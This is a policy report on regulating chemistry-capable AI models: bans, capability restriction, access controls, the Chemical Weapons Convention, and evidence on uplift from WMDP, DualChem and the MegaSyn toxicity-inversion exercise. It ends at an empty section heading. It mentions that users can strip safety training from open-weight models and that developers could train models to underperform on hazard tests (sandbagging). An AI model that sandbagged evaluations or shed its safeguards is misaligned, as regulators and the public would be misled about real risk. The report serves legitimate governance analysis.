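# Banning chemistry-capable AI models or limiting what they know: policy options for dual-use chemistry

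## Dual-use chemistry and the places where a limit can be set

Dual-use chemistry is chemical knowledge, material or equipment that people can use for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Artificial intelligence (AI) models that answer chemistry questions, predict how toxic a compound will be or plan how to make it are now part of drug research, and some of the same help would be useful to a person who wanted a chemical weapon. Governments and developers have three broad options. They can ban models that are capable in chemistry, deliberately make models worse at the dangerous part of the subject, or leave the knowledge in place and control what a model answers and for whom.

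### One set of data, two uses

Medicines and poisons both work by changing how the body functions. *Drugs as Chemical Weapons*, a 2023 review, finds that virtually every known group of chemical warfare agents has a direct or indirect link to medicine, and gives this shared principle as the reason.

Toxicity data show the overlap most plainly. Drug companies need to know early which candidates would harm patients, and *From Algorithms to Assets*, a 2026 review of AI in preclinical drug discovery, describes toxicity prediction as a fundamental step that helps chemists alter a molecule until the harmful effect shrinks or disappears. The older method, testing on cells and animals, is slow and expensive, and results from different species can contradict each other. Programs trained on past tests can do surprisingly well by comparison. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working-group report from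 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), cites one that reached 87% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on toxic and non-toxic substances) across nine toxicity tests and 190,000 chemicals. Repeating the animal tests gave the same result 81% of the time on average.

But a program that ranks compounds from safe to lethal is just as useful for finding lethal ones. In 2021 researchers demonstrated this with a commercial drug-discovery model that normally penalized predicted toxicity. They changed it to reward toxicity, and within hours it had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it rated as highly toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so whether they really were that toxic remains unknown. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, accordingly concludes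 only that a therapeutic tool can easily be redirected and that the search then produces many candidates.

A novel toxin designed on a computer also becomes a problem only if someone can produce and distribute it, as Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. Much of the export-control regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning chemical weapons, restricts the chemicals and their precursors but not information about them.

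### The kinds of AI system involved

The term "chemistry AI" covers programs that have little in common, so a limit that works for one can have no effect on another. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) sorts these programs by what they do.

A general language model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text, and acquires chemistry along with law, cookery and programming. It may therefore be chemistry-capable, meaning that it gives useful help with real chemical work, even if its developer never set out to build a chemistry tool. Experts and developers dispute which models meet that definition. Extra training on chemical material can improve a general model's chemistry further. Chemma's developers, for example, fine-tuned a language model on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions.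 In a case study that Kumar and colleagues describe, chemists working with Chemma found suitable conditions for a previously unreported reaction within 15 experiments.

Specialised models usually take in a molecule or reaction in machine-readable form and return a prediction, rather than holding a conversation. Some estimate properties such as toxicity or solubility, and others propose new molecules with requested properties. Reaction models predict a reaction's products or work backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials, which is called retrosynthesis. One of them, ReactionT5, has a reported accuracy of 97.5% for predicting products and 71.0% for retrosynthesis on its benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues caution against equating such scores with laboratory skill, because a model can score well by learning common reactions from the historical record and still fail on new ones.

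These specialised programs are awkward to regulate. A chatbot can refuse a harmful request, but refusal makes little sense for a program that turns one molecule into one number, so a provider would have to filter the output or vet the users instead. Computer-aided synthesis planning also goes back decades, long before today's chatbots, so a rule that covered only language models would miss much of the capable software.

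An agent is a language model inside a software loop that lets it choose and use tools such as a literature search, a chemistry program or a piece of code. ChemCrow and Coscientist are early examples. Some agents also connect to automated laboratories, which the OPCW working group divides into two types. A cloud laboratory runs experiments that remote customers submit through a web interface, and the working group cites a count of 15 organisations offering this. A self-driving laboratory uses AI to decide which experiment to run next. Most such automation is still found in advanced research settings. The working group worries that customers who never handle chemicals or equipment leave fewer of the purchase records that traditional monitoring relies on.

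When an agent's language model calls a retrosynthesis program and returns a route, the result belongs to the combination, as Kumar and colleagues stress, and it is hard to tell which component was responsible. Weakening the language model alone may therefore achieve less than it appears to, since the agent can look up some of what the model lacks or compute it with another program.

### Training data, weights and who holds them

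Training uses data to set a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers of language models usually begin with pretraining on a broad collection of text. In post-training, they use examples and feedback to shape how the model responds and what it declines to do. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, which the company pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). No person has read all of that text, so developers have to rely largely on automatic filters to control which chemistry goes in.

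The developer or another provider keeps the weights of a hosted model, and users can reach the model only through that provider's service. The provider sees each request and can screen it, screen the answer, keep a log or close the account. An open-weight model, such as Beam, has weights that anyone can download, run and retrain. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, observe that nobody actively moderates the inputs and outputs of open-weight models, and that other researchers have shown how users can circumvent their safety features.

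Specialised chemistry tools are distributed in similar ways. The OPCW working group found synthesis-planning software offered as cloud services, packages that companies install on their own premises and open-source programs that run locally. Some vendors do little or nothing to verify who their users are.

Reflection AI makes a serious case for openness, arguing that researchers can inspect open models, stress-test them and find their weaknesses, and that the benefits reach many people instead of a few. The company rates the chemical-weapons risk of its own model, Beam, as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A model can earn this rating because equally capable ones are already available, so the rating is little evidence of how dangerous the whole group is.

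### Four places for a limit

A limit can apply to whether a model exists, what it knows, what it will answer, or who may use it.

A prohibition is a legal bar on building, releasing or offering a class of model. A law could ban some of these acts and allow others. For example, it could let a company build a chemistry-capable model for its own research but forbid it to publish the weights.

Capability restriction makes a model worse at a chosen part of chemistry by changing what it learns or retains. In data filtering, developers remove the chosen material from the training data before the model learns from it. In unlearning, they alter a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. A newer idea is the removable module, a part of the model trained to hold one kind of knowledge so that deleting the part also deletes the knowledge. In an early example of filtering, OpenAI removed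 violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2.

Access restriction covers the two remaining places where a limit can be set. It leaves the capability in the model and limits what the model will answer and for whom. Providers can train a model to refuse, run separate filters over requests and answers, check users' identities and reserve some functions for approved people. Anderljung and Hazell describe how the provider of a drug-discovery model might block outputs above a certain level of predicted toxicity and let researchers working on countermeasures apply for an exemption.

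Refusal training is confusing to classify because it also changes the weights. It counts as access restriction here because a model that has learned to decline a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. Campbell and colleagues instead sort safeguards by whether they act on the data, the model or the moment of use, and their model group includes training that steers a model away from unsafe answers. Beam's reluctance to help with harmful requests, for example, comes in large part from post-training. The pretraining filters that Reflection AI describes removed duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" material, and the company plans to use filters tailored to individual harms in future training. Averaged over all the categories of harm in the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

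How well each limit lasts depends on who holds the weights:

| What the limit acts on | Option | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model exists | Prohibition | The provider can shut the service down | Effective mainly before release, since nobody can recall every copy |
| What it knows | Capability restriction | Applies to every user, including those with good reason to ask | Stays with the weights, though users may retrain the model |
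| What it will answer | Access restriction | The provider can screen requests and answers, and revise the rules | Refusal training stays with the weights, but users can undo it; the provider's filters do not follow |
| Who may use it | Access restriction | The provider can verify users and close accounts | Lapses once anyone can download the weights |

Anderljung and Hazell use "capability restriction" much more broadly than this report, which uses the term only for limits on a model's capability. They include control over who gets access to a model, what they may use it for, whether a filter checks the output and who can obtain the resources to build one. These controls count because they reduce the capability of a person who intends harm. Anderljung and Hazell judge capability restrictions to be warranted for AI that predicts toxins, but the main AI measure they propose is the controlled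 service with filters and exemptions, which this report would call an access restriction. Their argument therefore supports weakening models less than the wording suggests. They also warn that restrictions of any kind may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, a balance they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

### Can the dangerous part be separated?

The choice among the options depends largely on whether dangerous chemical knowledge can be separated from the rest. This is difficult because of entanglement, the degree to which dangerous and ordinary knowledge depend on the same facts and skills.

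There are good reasons to expect hazardous and benign chemical knowledge to overlap a lot. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review, notes that dangerous chemical knowledge is difficult even to define, because a compound's hazards depend on context; household bleach, for example, is fairly harmless unless misused. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) goes further and argues that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither keyword filters nor crude removal from inside the model can separate them. That claim helps the paper's case for an alternative to removal. Campbell and colleagues have the opposite incentive, since they propose a way of censoring chemical data, but they concede that their approach assumes sensitive and ordinary molecules occupy distinct regions of chemical space. They write that this may not hold for every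 property and would need checking case by case.

Dangerous knowledge is probably easier to separate from useful chemistry in some areas than in others, though. Campbell and colleagues suggest the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of listed chemicals as a baseline for deciding what counts as sensitive. A developer could probably find and remove facts about a listed warfare agent. The general skill of planning a synthesis seems harder to isolate, because medicinal chemists rely on it every day. If most of the danger comes from specific facts, a developer could remove them with little harm to science. But if it comes from the general skill, any restriction strong enough to matter would also impair ordinary chemistry, and limiting the model's capabilities would start to resemble a prohibition.

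## How much AI models add to the risk of chemical weapons

Limiting AI models can only prevent harm that the models would have added. Experts disagree about how much harm that is, partly because they cite the same evidence for three different claims: that a model knows dangerous chemistry, that a person performs better with the model's help than without it (an improvement researchers call uplift), and that models make a chemical attack more likely. One claim can be true while the next is false. A model's knowledge may not help anyone if the same facts are in every university library, and a person who writes a better plan with a model's help may still be unable to carry it out.

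| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows dangerous chemistry | Its answers to questions on hazardous topics | Whether a person could use the answers |
| The model improves a person's performance | A comparison of people working with and without it, ideally in a laboratory | Whether someone who wanted a weapon would get any further |
| The model makes an attack more likely | Cases of real misuse, and an understanding of what stops attackers now | How much of any change comes from AI |

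Most of the published evidence on chemistry concerns what models know.

### Scores on hazardous chemistry

The usual test of a model's hazardous chemistry knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which the data and testing company Scale AI published with the Center for AI Safety. Its chemistry part has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. The questions leave out directly hazardous information because publishing it would do harm. According to Scale AI's *Introducing WMDP*, they cover foundational and related knowledge a step away from the sensitive material. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that does badly probably lacks much of the hazardous knowledge too. A high score only makes it more likely that the model has that knowledge, and the model may still be unable to combine the facts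 into a working sequence of steps.

Recent open-weight models pass comfortably. Reflection AI measured 78.2% for GLM-5.3, 77% for Kimi K3 and 62.4% for its own Beam, and warned that higher accuracy alone does not demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 76.5%, plus or minus about four points, for Llama 4 Maverick, an older model from Meta. The two sets of tests may have differed in their details, but on these figures the best open-weight score hardly changed from one generation of models to the next.

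Meanwhile, AI models have improved at chemistry. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces a test of 99 problems from published medicinal-chemistry research, on which GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit and the later GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5%. These are different models from a different company, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that WMDP's chemistry questions may no longer capture much of the improvement that matters. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in biology. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, they report that many test tasks had stopped being informative and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which in theory matter most for real risks. *SciHazard* (2026), which proposes a rival test, also argues that existing tests measure the recall of facts and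 have little to do with how misuse would unfold.

Some evidence of what AI models know about dangerous chemicals is weaker than it first appears. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* measured how predictable the written structures of 2,000 chemicals were to twelve open-weight models. The 1,000 toxic compounds were more predictable to every model than the 1,000 non-toxic ones. But the toxic compounds came from the "Health Hazard" class of the international labelling system, which mainly covers long-term harms such as cancer, not the rapid poisoning that a warfare agent causes. Predicting a compound's structure also does not show that a model can explain how to make it. The pattern could simply mean that people write more about chemicals with known hazards.

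### The MegaSyn exercise

Policy discussions of AI and chemical weapons cite the toxicity exercise described earlier more than any other experiment. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers used a program called MegaSyn, which listed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours.

The researchers produced only that list of predictions. They did not make or test the molecules. They also did not investigate whether anyone could make them, or whether the compounds would be stable enough to store or practical to produce in quantity. An attacker with a list of 40,000 candidates would still have to find out which ones work, which is slow and dangerous.

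The exercise is good evidence that a specialised program can propose dangerous candidate molecules quickly. It provides almost no evidence about uplift, because the people running it were professionals using their own software and nobody compared their results with what they could have done without it. An amateur would probably gain little from new molecules anyway, since the agents that armies used in the twentieth century are already lethal.

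Novelty could matter more to a state or well-funded group that wanted a compound outside the lists of controlled chemicals. The OPCW working group reports that thousands of potential relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. It treats this partly as an opportunity, and recommends that the organisation use AI tools to map these compounds and prepare for them before anyone else exploits them.

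### DualChem and the question of uplift

DualChem, a test released in October 2026, provides more direct evidence about people. Scale AI and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, created it. Scale AI's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

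Chemistry experts wrote the test's 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis procedures, purification, validation and information management. None includes a stated harmful purpose. A legitimate researcher or a would-be attacker might ask any of them, and the model has no way to tell which one is asking.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% on the questions, and the best scored about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and about 48% with it.

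If the result holds up, it supports the claim that models improve people's performance on chemistry questions. But Scale AI's announcement does not give the number of participants or a margin of error, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also does not explain how the researchers assigned people to work with or without AI, or whether the same people did both.

The announcement also omits what the unaided participants were allowed to use, which may be the most important gap. If they worked from memory, the 16 points include whatever a search engine or a textbook would have added, and an attacker already has those. Measuring what the model itself contributes would require giving both groups internet access and only one group the model.

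With AI help, participants scored about 48%, close to the 50% that an average model scored alone and well below the best model. If the participants and models faced comparable questions, many participants were perhaps passing on the model's answers without catching its mistakes.

An error rate like that matters a great deal in work with several steps. As an illustration, if a project had five steps that all had to succeed, and the test scores were the chances of getting each step right, the chance of completing the project would be about 0.3% at the unaided score and 2.5% at the aided one. Most attempts would fail in both cases, but the model would make success more than seven times as likely. Real laboratory steps are not exam questions, and a person can repeat a failed step, so these figures don't estimate real chances of success. The example does show why people can draw opposite conclusions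 from the same modest test result.

Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a novice gains from a language model. But people with chemistry degrees are not ordinary novices, since they can phrase a technical question and may notice when an answer is absurd. The published figures do not show whether someone without that training would gain more, because they start with less knowledge, or gain less, because they cannot use the answer.

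DualChem also tested the models' own judgement. They often identified a question as dual-use and then answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. The models' ratings of how serious each question was also agreed only weakly with those of the experts. These results are a problem for safeguards that depend on a model refusing. The models may not have been wrong to answer, though, because every question in the test has a legitimate use, and a model that refused them all would be of little help to a chemist.

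Scale AI has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy in one respect, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether the questions measure what the company claims. Scale AI sells testing services and hopes governments will order more tests of this kind, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

### A laboratory trial in biology

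*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work. This tests whether language models help people make something more directly than having the models answer questions does. Some participants had help from language models, and the others had only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without them.

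Although the models score well on biology tests, they did not help more novices complete the work in this trial. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones.

The result may not carry over to chemistry, partly because the practical skills are different. Keeping living cells healthy and uncontaminated is not much like controlling a reaction or working safely with a poison. A novice could find one set of skills much easier than the other, and a model could be better at explaining one of them.

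In the discussion under the essay *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, its author observes that a pathogen can multiply by spreading from person to person, whereas the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone produces and releases. A small laboratory success would therefore take a biological attacker further than a chemical one. The chemical attacker would still have to produce much more, which brings new technical problems and a greater danger of self-poisoning.

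Even if language models helped novices more with small-scale chemistry than they did with biology, the overall effect on chemical weapons could be smaller. A trial could measure how much the models help novices with small-scale chemistry by using harmless compounds that need similar techniques, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Where developers draw the line

Developers make their own judgements about a model's risks before releasing it, and these influence which safeguards they apply. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It explains that the model still has several weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 for an earlier model,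 Claude Mythos 5.1, and that these limit its ability to stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, from a less powerful line of models, as having CB-1 capabilities.

A developer can treat a model as having a capability as a precaution, without proof that the model helps anyone in practice. The "CB-1" designation is therefore not a finding that Claude enables amateurs to make known weapons. Anthropic judged that the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, and said that this was uncertain.

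OpenAI has a comparable threshold in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help that would let them create known threats. OpenAI first applied this level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

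On novel weapons, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June 2026, again places the company's newest models below CB-2 but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. The company also said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, even though it judged that the model did not meet the definition of CB-2.

That definition has changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, the threshold used to concern assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but taken literally, the new wording is harder to meet, because a model could speed up a competent team considerably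 without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy. Comparing "below CB-2" verdicts from before and after the change therefore requires checking which definition applied.

It is also hard to tell how much these verdicts depend on chemistry. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that Anthropic depends on tests that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers was an RNA sequence design task, which is biology. Anthropic describes the extra safeguards on Opus 5.5 as biological. Reflection AI used human participants to study biological uplift, but the evidence it describes for chemical weapons consists of the WMDP exam and tests of whether Beam gives or refuses harmful help. A joint "chemical and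 biological" rating can therefore rest largely on biology, which makes it weak support for a rule about chemistry alone.

### Materials, skill and production

The main reason to doubt that models add much to the risk of an attack is that a lack of information may not be what holds attackers back. The OPCW working group writes that illicit production of highly toxic chemicals has historically required extensive tacit knowledge, the practical know-how chemists gain from fixing failed reactions, improving conditions and scaling up. A would-be producer also needed starting materials, specialised equipment and suppliers. A chatbot cannot provide materials or equipment, so if most would-be attackers fail for lack of materials, a better plan will not help them succeed.

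This bottleneck argument has recent expert support. In the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), the members who studied automation said that making and handling toxic chemicals still needs substantial human intervention and expertise, for economic, safety and scalability reasons. They concluded that this limits the immediate risk of misuse.

Advice from an AI model cannot give a person access to a controlled chemical, but it might make up for some lack of skill. Part of tacit knowledge is knowing what to do when something goes wrong, and a model, unlike a book, can suggest a cause when a user describes a failed experiment. The OPCW working group finds that AI planning tools can lower technical barriers and shorten the search for a workable route, and it cites assessments that automation and AI may "deskill" complex tasks. Experiments are needed to show how far advice can replace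 practice at the bench, and the biology trial is a reason to be cautious about assuming that it can.

### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories are the most serious challenge to the bottleneck argument, because they could supply equipment and skill as well as information. In its March 2026 report, the OPCW working group describes how AI planning tools and remote laboratories could in principle be combined to let a customer design a complex molecule and have it made without touching a chemical or operating a machine. It adds that newer AI agents can pursue a broad goal for long periods, coordinate several stages of the work and try different approaches in parallel with little guidance. Together, these developments would make a person's own practical skill less of a limit on what they can get made.

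On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American firm, told the working group about software that guides users, including non-experts, through making or formulating a medicine. The firm is also developing cameras that check that the operator has the right materials and is taking the right action. According to the OPCW summary, members discussing the potential for misuse noted that synthesis becomes more approachable but the initial design still takes expertise. A few specialists prepare a procedure, and many people with less training can then follow it. An attacker would need to obtain a suitable procedure or have an AI system write one reliably, and nobody has publicly demonstrated that an AI system can do this for a chemical weapon.

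Someone who wanted to make a poison through a remote laboratory would face another bottleneck, because they would have to get the provider to accept the order and then get the product out of the building. The OPCW working group notes that such laboratories could even improve transparency through standard protocols and digital records, if their operators design and govern them well. It also cites a review of self-driving laboratories that found the safety and security concerns manageable, given strong cybersecurity, clear human accountability and early action.

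An attacker who owned a laboratory would not need an outside provider, which could refuse the work. But the laboratory would cost money and need people to install, supply and repair it, which puts it beyond most individuals for now. The working group expects these barriers to fall as companies sell more modular equipment and better control software, but it also cites a review that found the technology's long-term course hard to predict. It recommends that the OPCW follow the field continuously and list warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms.

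The two OPCW documents conflict less than they appear to, because the meeting summary covers the immediate risk, which its participants considered limited, while the March report focuses more on where the technology is heading. Neither describes a case in which someone used an automated laboratory to make a chemical weapon. At present, the argument about automation is a good reason to regulate laboratories and watch them closely, but a weaker reason to believe that a language model alone has already removed the practical obstacles.

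### Known attempts at misuse

Reports of actual misuse are the closest thing to evidence about attacks, and the most detailed recent ones again concern biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes five cases over about ten months, three involving viruses and two toxins. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, so those two cases are the closest to chemistry.

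The evidence of intent is mixed. In one of the virus cases, the user wanted help with a grant application that appeared to come from civilian researchers, but Anthropic found that the work would take place at a military facility. The company acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether a question is meant to help develop a weapon, develop a vaccine or forecast how a disease will spread. The cases were attempts to get help with research, and Anthropic's account does not show how much difference Claude's answers would have made. Its figures also exclude people who used another developer's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

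Several of the users presented themselves as researchers preparing funded projects, and some had apparent links to institutions. If that is accurate, they would face fewer of the obstacles that stop an amateur. They might already have laboratories, suppliers and trained colleagues, and a model's expert advice could be what they lack. The bottleneck argument is weakest for these users, but they are also the most able to manage without any particular model, because they can hire specialists or switch to another system.

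Counting attacks is unlikely to show soon how much AI models add to the risk. Chemical attacks are rare, so a change in their likelihood could go unnoticed for years, and a single incident would not establish that AI had caused it. For now, anyone estimating the added risk has to combine fairly good evidence about the knowledge models contain with thin evidence about how much they improve people's ability to do chemistry, and then judge how many capable people want a chemical weapon.

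## What a ban would forbid, and what the law forbids now

A legal ban on chemistry-capable models would have to specify what it makes unlawful. It could target at least five things: a harmful purpose, a dataset, training a model beyond some level of chemical skill, releasing its weights, or offering it to the public. Each option would apply to different people, and some violations would be much easier to prove than others.

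### Five things a law could forbid

A ban on harmful purposes would apply to everyone who uses a model and to any developer who built one to help make weapons. Prosecutors would have to prove intent from messages, purchases or plans. The United States already has a similar rule for information in Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to distribute information about making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that it be used for a violent federal crime, or to give it to someone known to be planning one. A chatbot's developer normally doesn't know what a particular user is planning, so such a law would rarely apply to the developer.

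A ban on datasets would bind the people who collect, sell or train on the forbidden material, and finding that material in the training data would prove a breach. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), the non-profit Future of Life Institute recommends that the US government prohibit companies by law from training language models on hazardous information. It also suggests new classification levels to mark what counts as hazardous. Software could check a corpus against a list of forbidden documents, but would have more trouble detecting a paraphrase or the same facts scattered across several harmless papers. The law would also have to specify whether a developer who accidentally included a forbidden document among trillions of words had committed an offence.

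If the law instead forbade training a model above a certain level of chemical skill, it would bind developers, and a test result would prove the breach. But a model can be tested only after at least some of its training, so a developer could break the law before anyone knew. Lawmakers could require tests at intervals during training, or limit something the developer knows in advance, such as the amount of computation. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded how ready such tools are. They found no technical obstacle to setting limits on training computation, but thought that defining measurable capability limits would still take significant effort. They were writing about dangerous AI in general, and limits on chemical skill would probably be even harder to define, given how much experts disagree about what the existing chemistry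 tests show.

A ban on release is simpler to enforce because publishing a model's weights is a public act. The ban would apply to the developer, and could extend to websites that host the files and people who upload them again. The prosecutor would still have to show that the ban covered the model. Chaudhry and Klein would restrict the release of any system that people could use to discover dangerous toxins, or could modify for that use. Including modifiable systems is sensible, because people do retrain open-weight models. But almost any strong general model can learn more chemistry from extra training, so the restriction could cover nearly all of them unless it set a limit on how much work the modification takes.

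A ban on offering a model to the public would apply to providers of hosted models and vendors of chemistry software. An inspector could open an account and see what the service does. Companies could still use their models in their own laboratories. If the law also let them serve approved customers, the ban would be hard to distinguish from a strict access restriction.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and purpose

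The main existing ban in this field, the Chemical Weapons Convention, depends on a chemical's intended purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is an ordinary industrial chemical, but someone who releases it to poison people is using a chemical weapon.

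The treaty also contains three schedules of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection under rules of varying strictness. Schedule 1 mostly covers agents with little or no peaceful use, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses. The schedules guide inspections but do not limit the ban, which also applies to unlisted chemicals, such as chlorine, when they are used as weapons. A newly invented poison falls under the treaty as soon as someone makes it as a weapon, even if no government knows it exists. This is useful when software can propose new compounds quickly. Chaudhry and Klein note that most of the new molecules from the MegaSyn exercise were on no government watch-list.

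A model is not a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it is not a toxic chemical, a munition, or equipment designed specifically for using such a munition. But Article I forbids states to develop chemical weapons or to assist anyone in a prohibited activity, so a government that trained a model for a chemical weapons programme would probably be in breach even though the model itself was legal. Article VII requires states to make the same activities crimes for individuals.

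The general purpose criterion is harder to apply to a model with many users than to a stock of chemicals. A stock usually has one holder, and inspectors can compare the holder's stated use with the amount held. A laboratory would struggle to justify having tonnes of a poison that it claims to use by the gram. A popular chatbot has no comparable quantity to check, and its users have thousands of different purposes, nearly all of them innocent. Its developer can truthfully say that the model's purpose is to help people with their questions.

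A law based on purpose can still govern what each person does with the model. The nearest equivalent to a suspicious quantity is a suspicious pattern of use. The OPCW working group lists several, such as repeated or escalating high-risk requests, anonymised access for sensitive work, and the rapid design of new precursors for no clear commercial or research reason. The provider of a hosted model can watch for these patterns, but nobody can watch a copy running on a private computer, so police would have to find out the user's intentions some other way.

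The MegaSyn researchers generated predicted poisons to warn people about misuse. A law based on purpose would not punish them but would punish an attacker who ran the same program with the same settings, while a ban on the program would punish both. The law based on purpose is fairer, but it gives the authorities no reason to act until they have evidence of a person's purpose, and by then an attacker may already have what they wanted.

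The OPCW's working group acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although it could contribute to certification standards. None of the group's 16 recommendations is to ban models.

### Which models would count?

Most of the possible bans also need a definition of the models they cover. A law could define "chemistry-capable" by the subject a model is designed for, by its score on a test, or by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Four ordinary kinds of model show how differently these definitions would work:

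| Model | Designed for chemistry | High score on a written chemistry test | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot trained on textbooks, among much else | Missed | Caught if it scores well | Caught only if it is among the largest |
| Toxicity predictor | Caught | Missed, since it cannot take the test | Almost certainly missed |
| Synthesis planner | Caught | Missed, since it cannot take the test | Almost certainly missed |
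| Drug-discovery generator | Caught | Missed, since it cannot take the test | Almost certainly missed |

A definition based on subject would cover all three specialised programs but miss the chatbot, the only one of the four that a novice could use without training. Lawmakers could extend the definition to any model trained on chemistry texts, but that would include almost every general model on the market. Subject is also a poor guide to danger, because a definition based on it would include programs that plan the synthesis of new plastics or predict that a drug candidate may damage the liver.

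A written test such as WMDP can measure a chatbot directly, but which models it banned would depend heavily on where lawmakers set the limit. A limit of 70%, for example, would ban GLM-5.3 but allow Beam. Nobody has shown that such a limit would separate dangerous models from safe ones. Developers would have a strong incentive to train a model to do badly on the test while keeping its other chemistry skills, so the questions would have to stay secret and change often.

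Specialised programs would need their own tests. A regulator could measure, for example, how accurately a program predicts toxicity or how often a planner finds a workable route. But drug researchers want to raise those same scores. A ban on toxicity predictors above a certain accuracy would remove those that best protect patients, so only unreliable ones would remain available.

Training compute is easier to define and harder to manipulate, which is why several frontier-AI laws use it, but it has little to do with chemistry. According to Chaudhry and Klein, MegaSyn produced its list in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. Assuming a trillion operations a second, six hours comes to about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, nearly five billion times fewer than the 10²⁶ in the table. The comparison is rough, because MegaSyn spent those hours generating molecules and the legal limits count training, but no plausible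 correction would close a gap of that size.

Even a large chatbot may fall below the limit. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times a model's parameters times its training tokens. This gives about 7 × 10²⁵ operations for Beam's pretraining, and the true figure is lower if Beam used only some of its parameters on each token. A lower limit would cover Beam and many other general models, including ones that are bad at chemistry, and a limit low enough to cover MegaSyn would also cover ordinary computers. Barnett and colleagues rate monitoring consumer computers among the least developed options they considered.

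A more promising definition would be based on tests for specific dangerous abilities, whatever the model's subject or size. The OPCW working group cites a proposal for biology in which developers would run "red-flag" tests to find out whether a model can significantly help with high-consequence misuse. The group thinks vendors of synthesis planners could do something similar. Such tests would suit specialised programs better than a chatbot exam does, but someone would have to write a separate test for each ability and decide how much help is too much.

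Some legitimate users would need exemptions under any of these definitions. The working group recommends that the OPCW explore using AI synthesis planning to find routes from uncontrolled chemicals to known warfare agents, because the inspection system does not cover those routes. Without an exemption, a ban on capable synthesis planners could make it illegal to supply them to the OPCW, which enforces the treaty.

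### Current law in Europe and the United States

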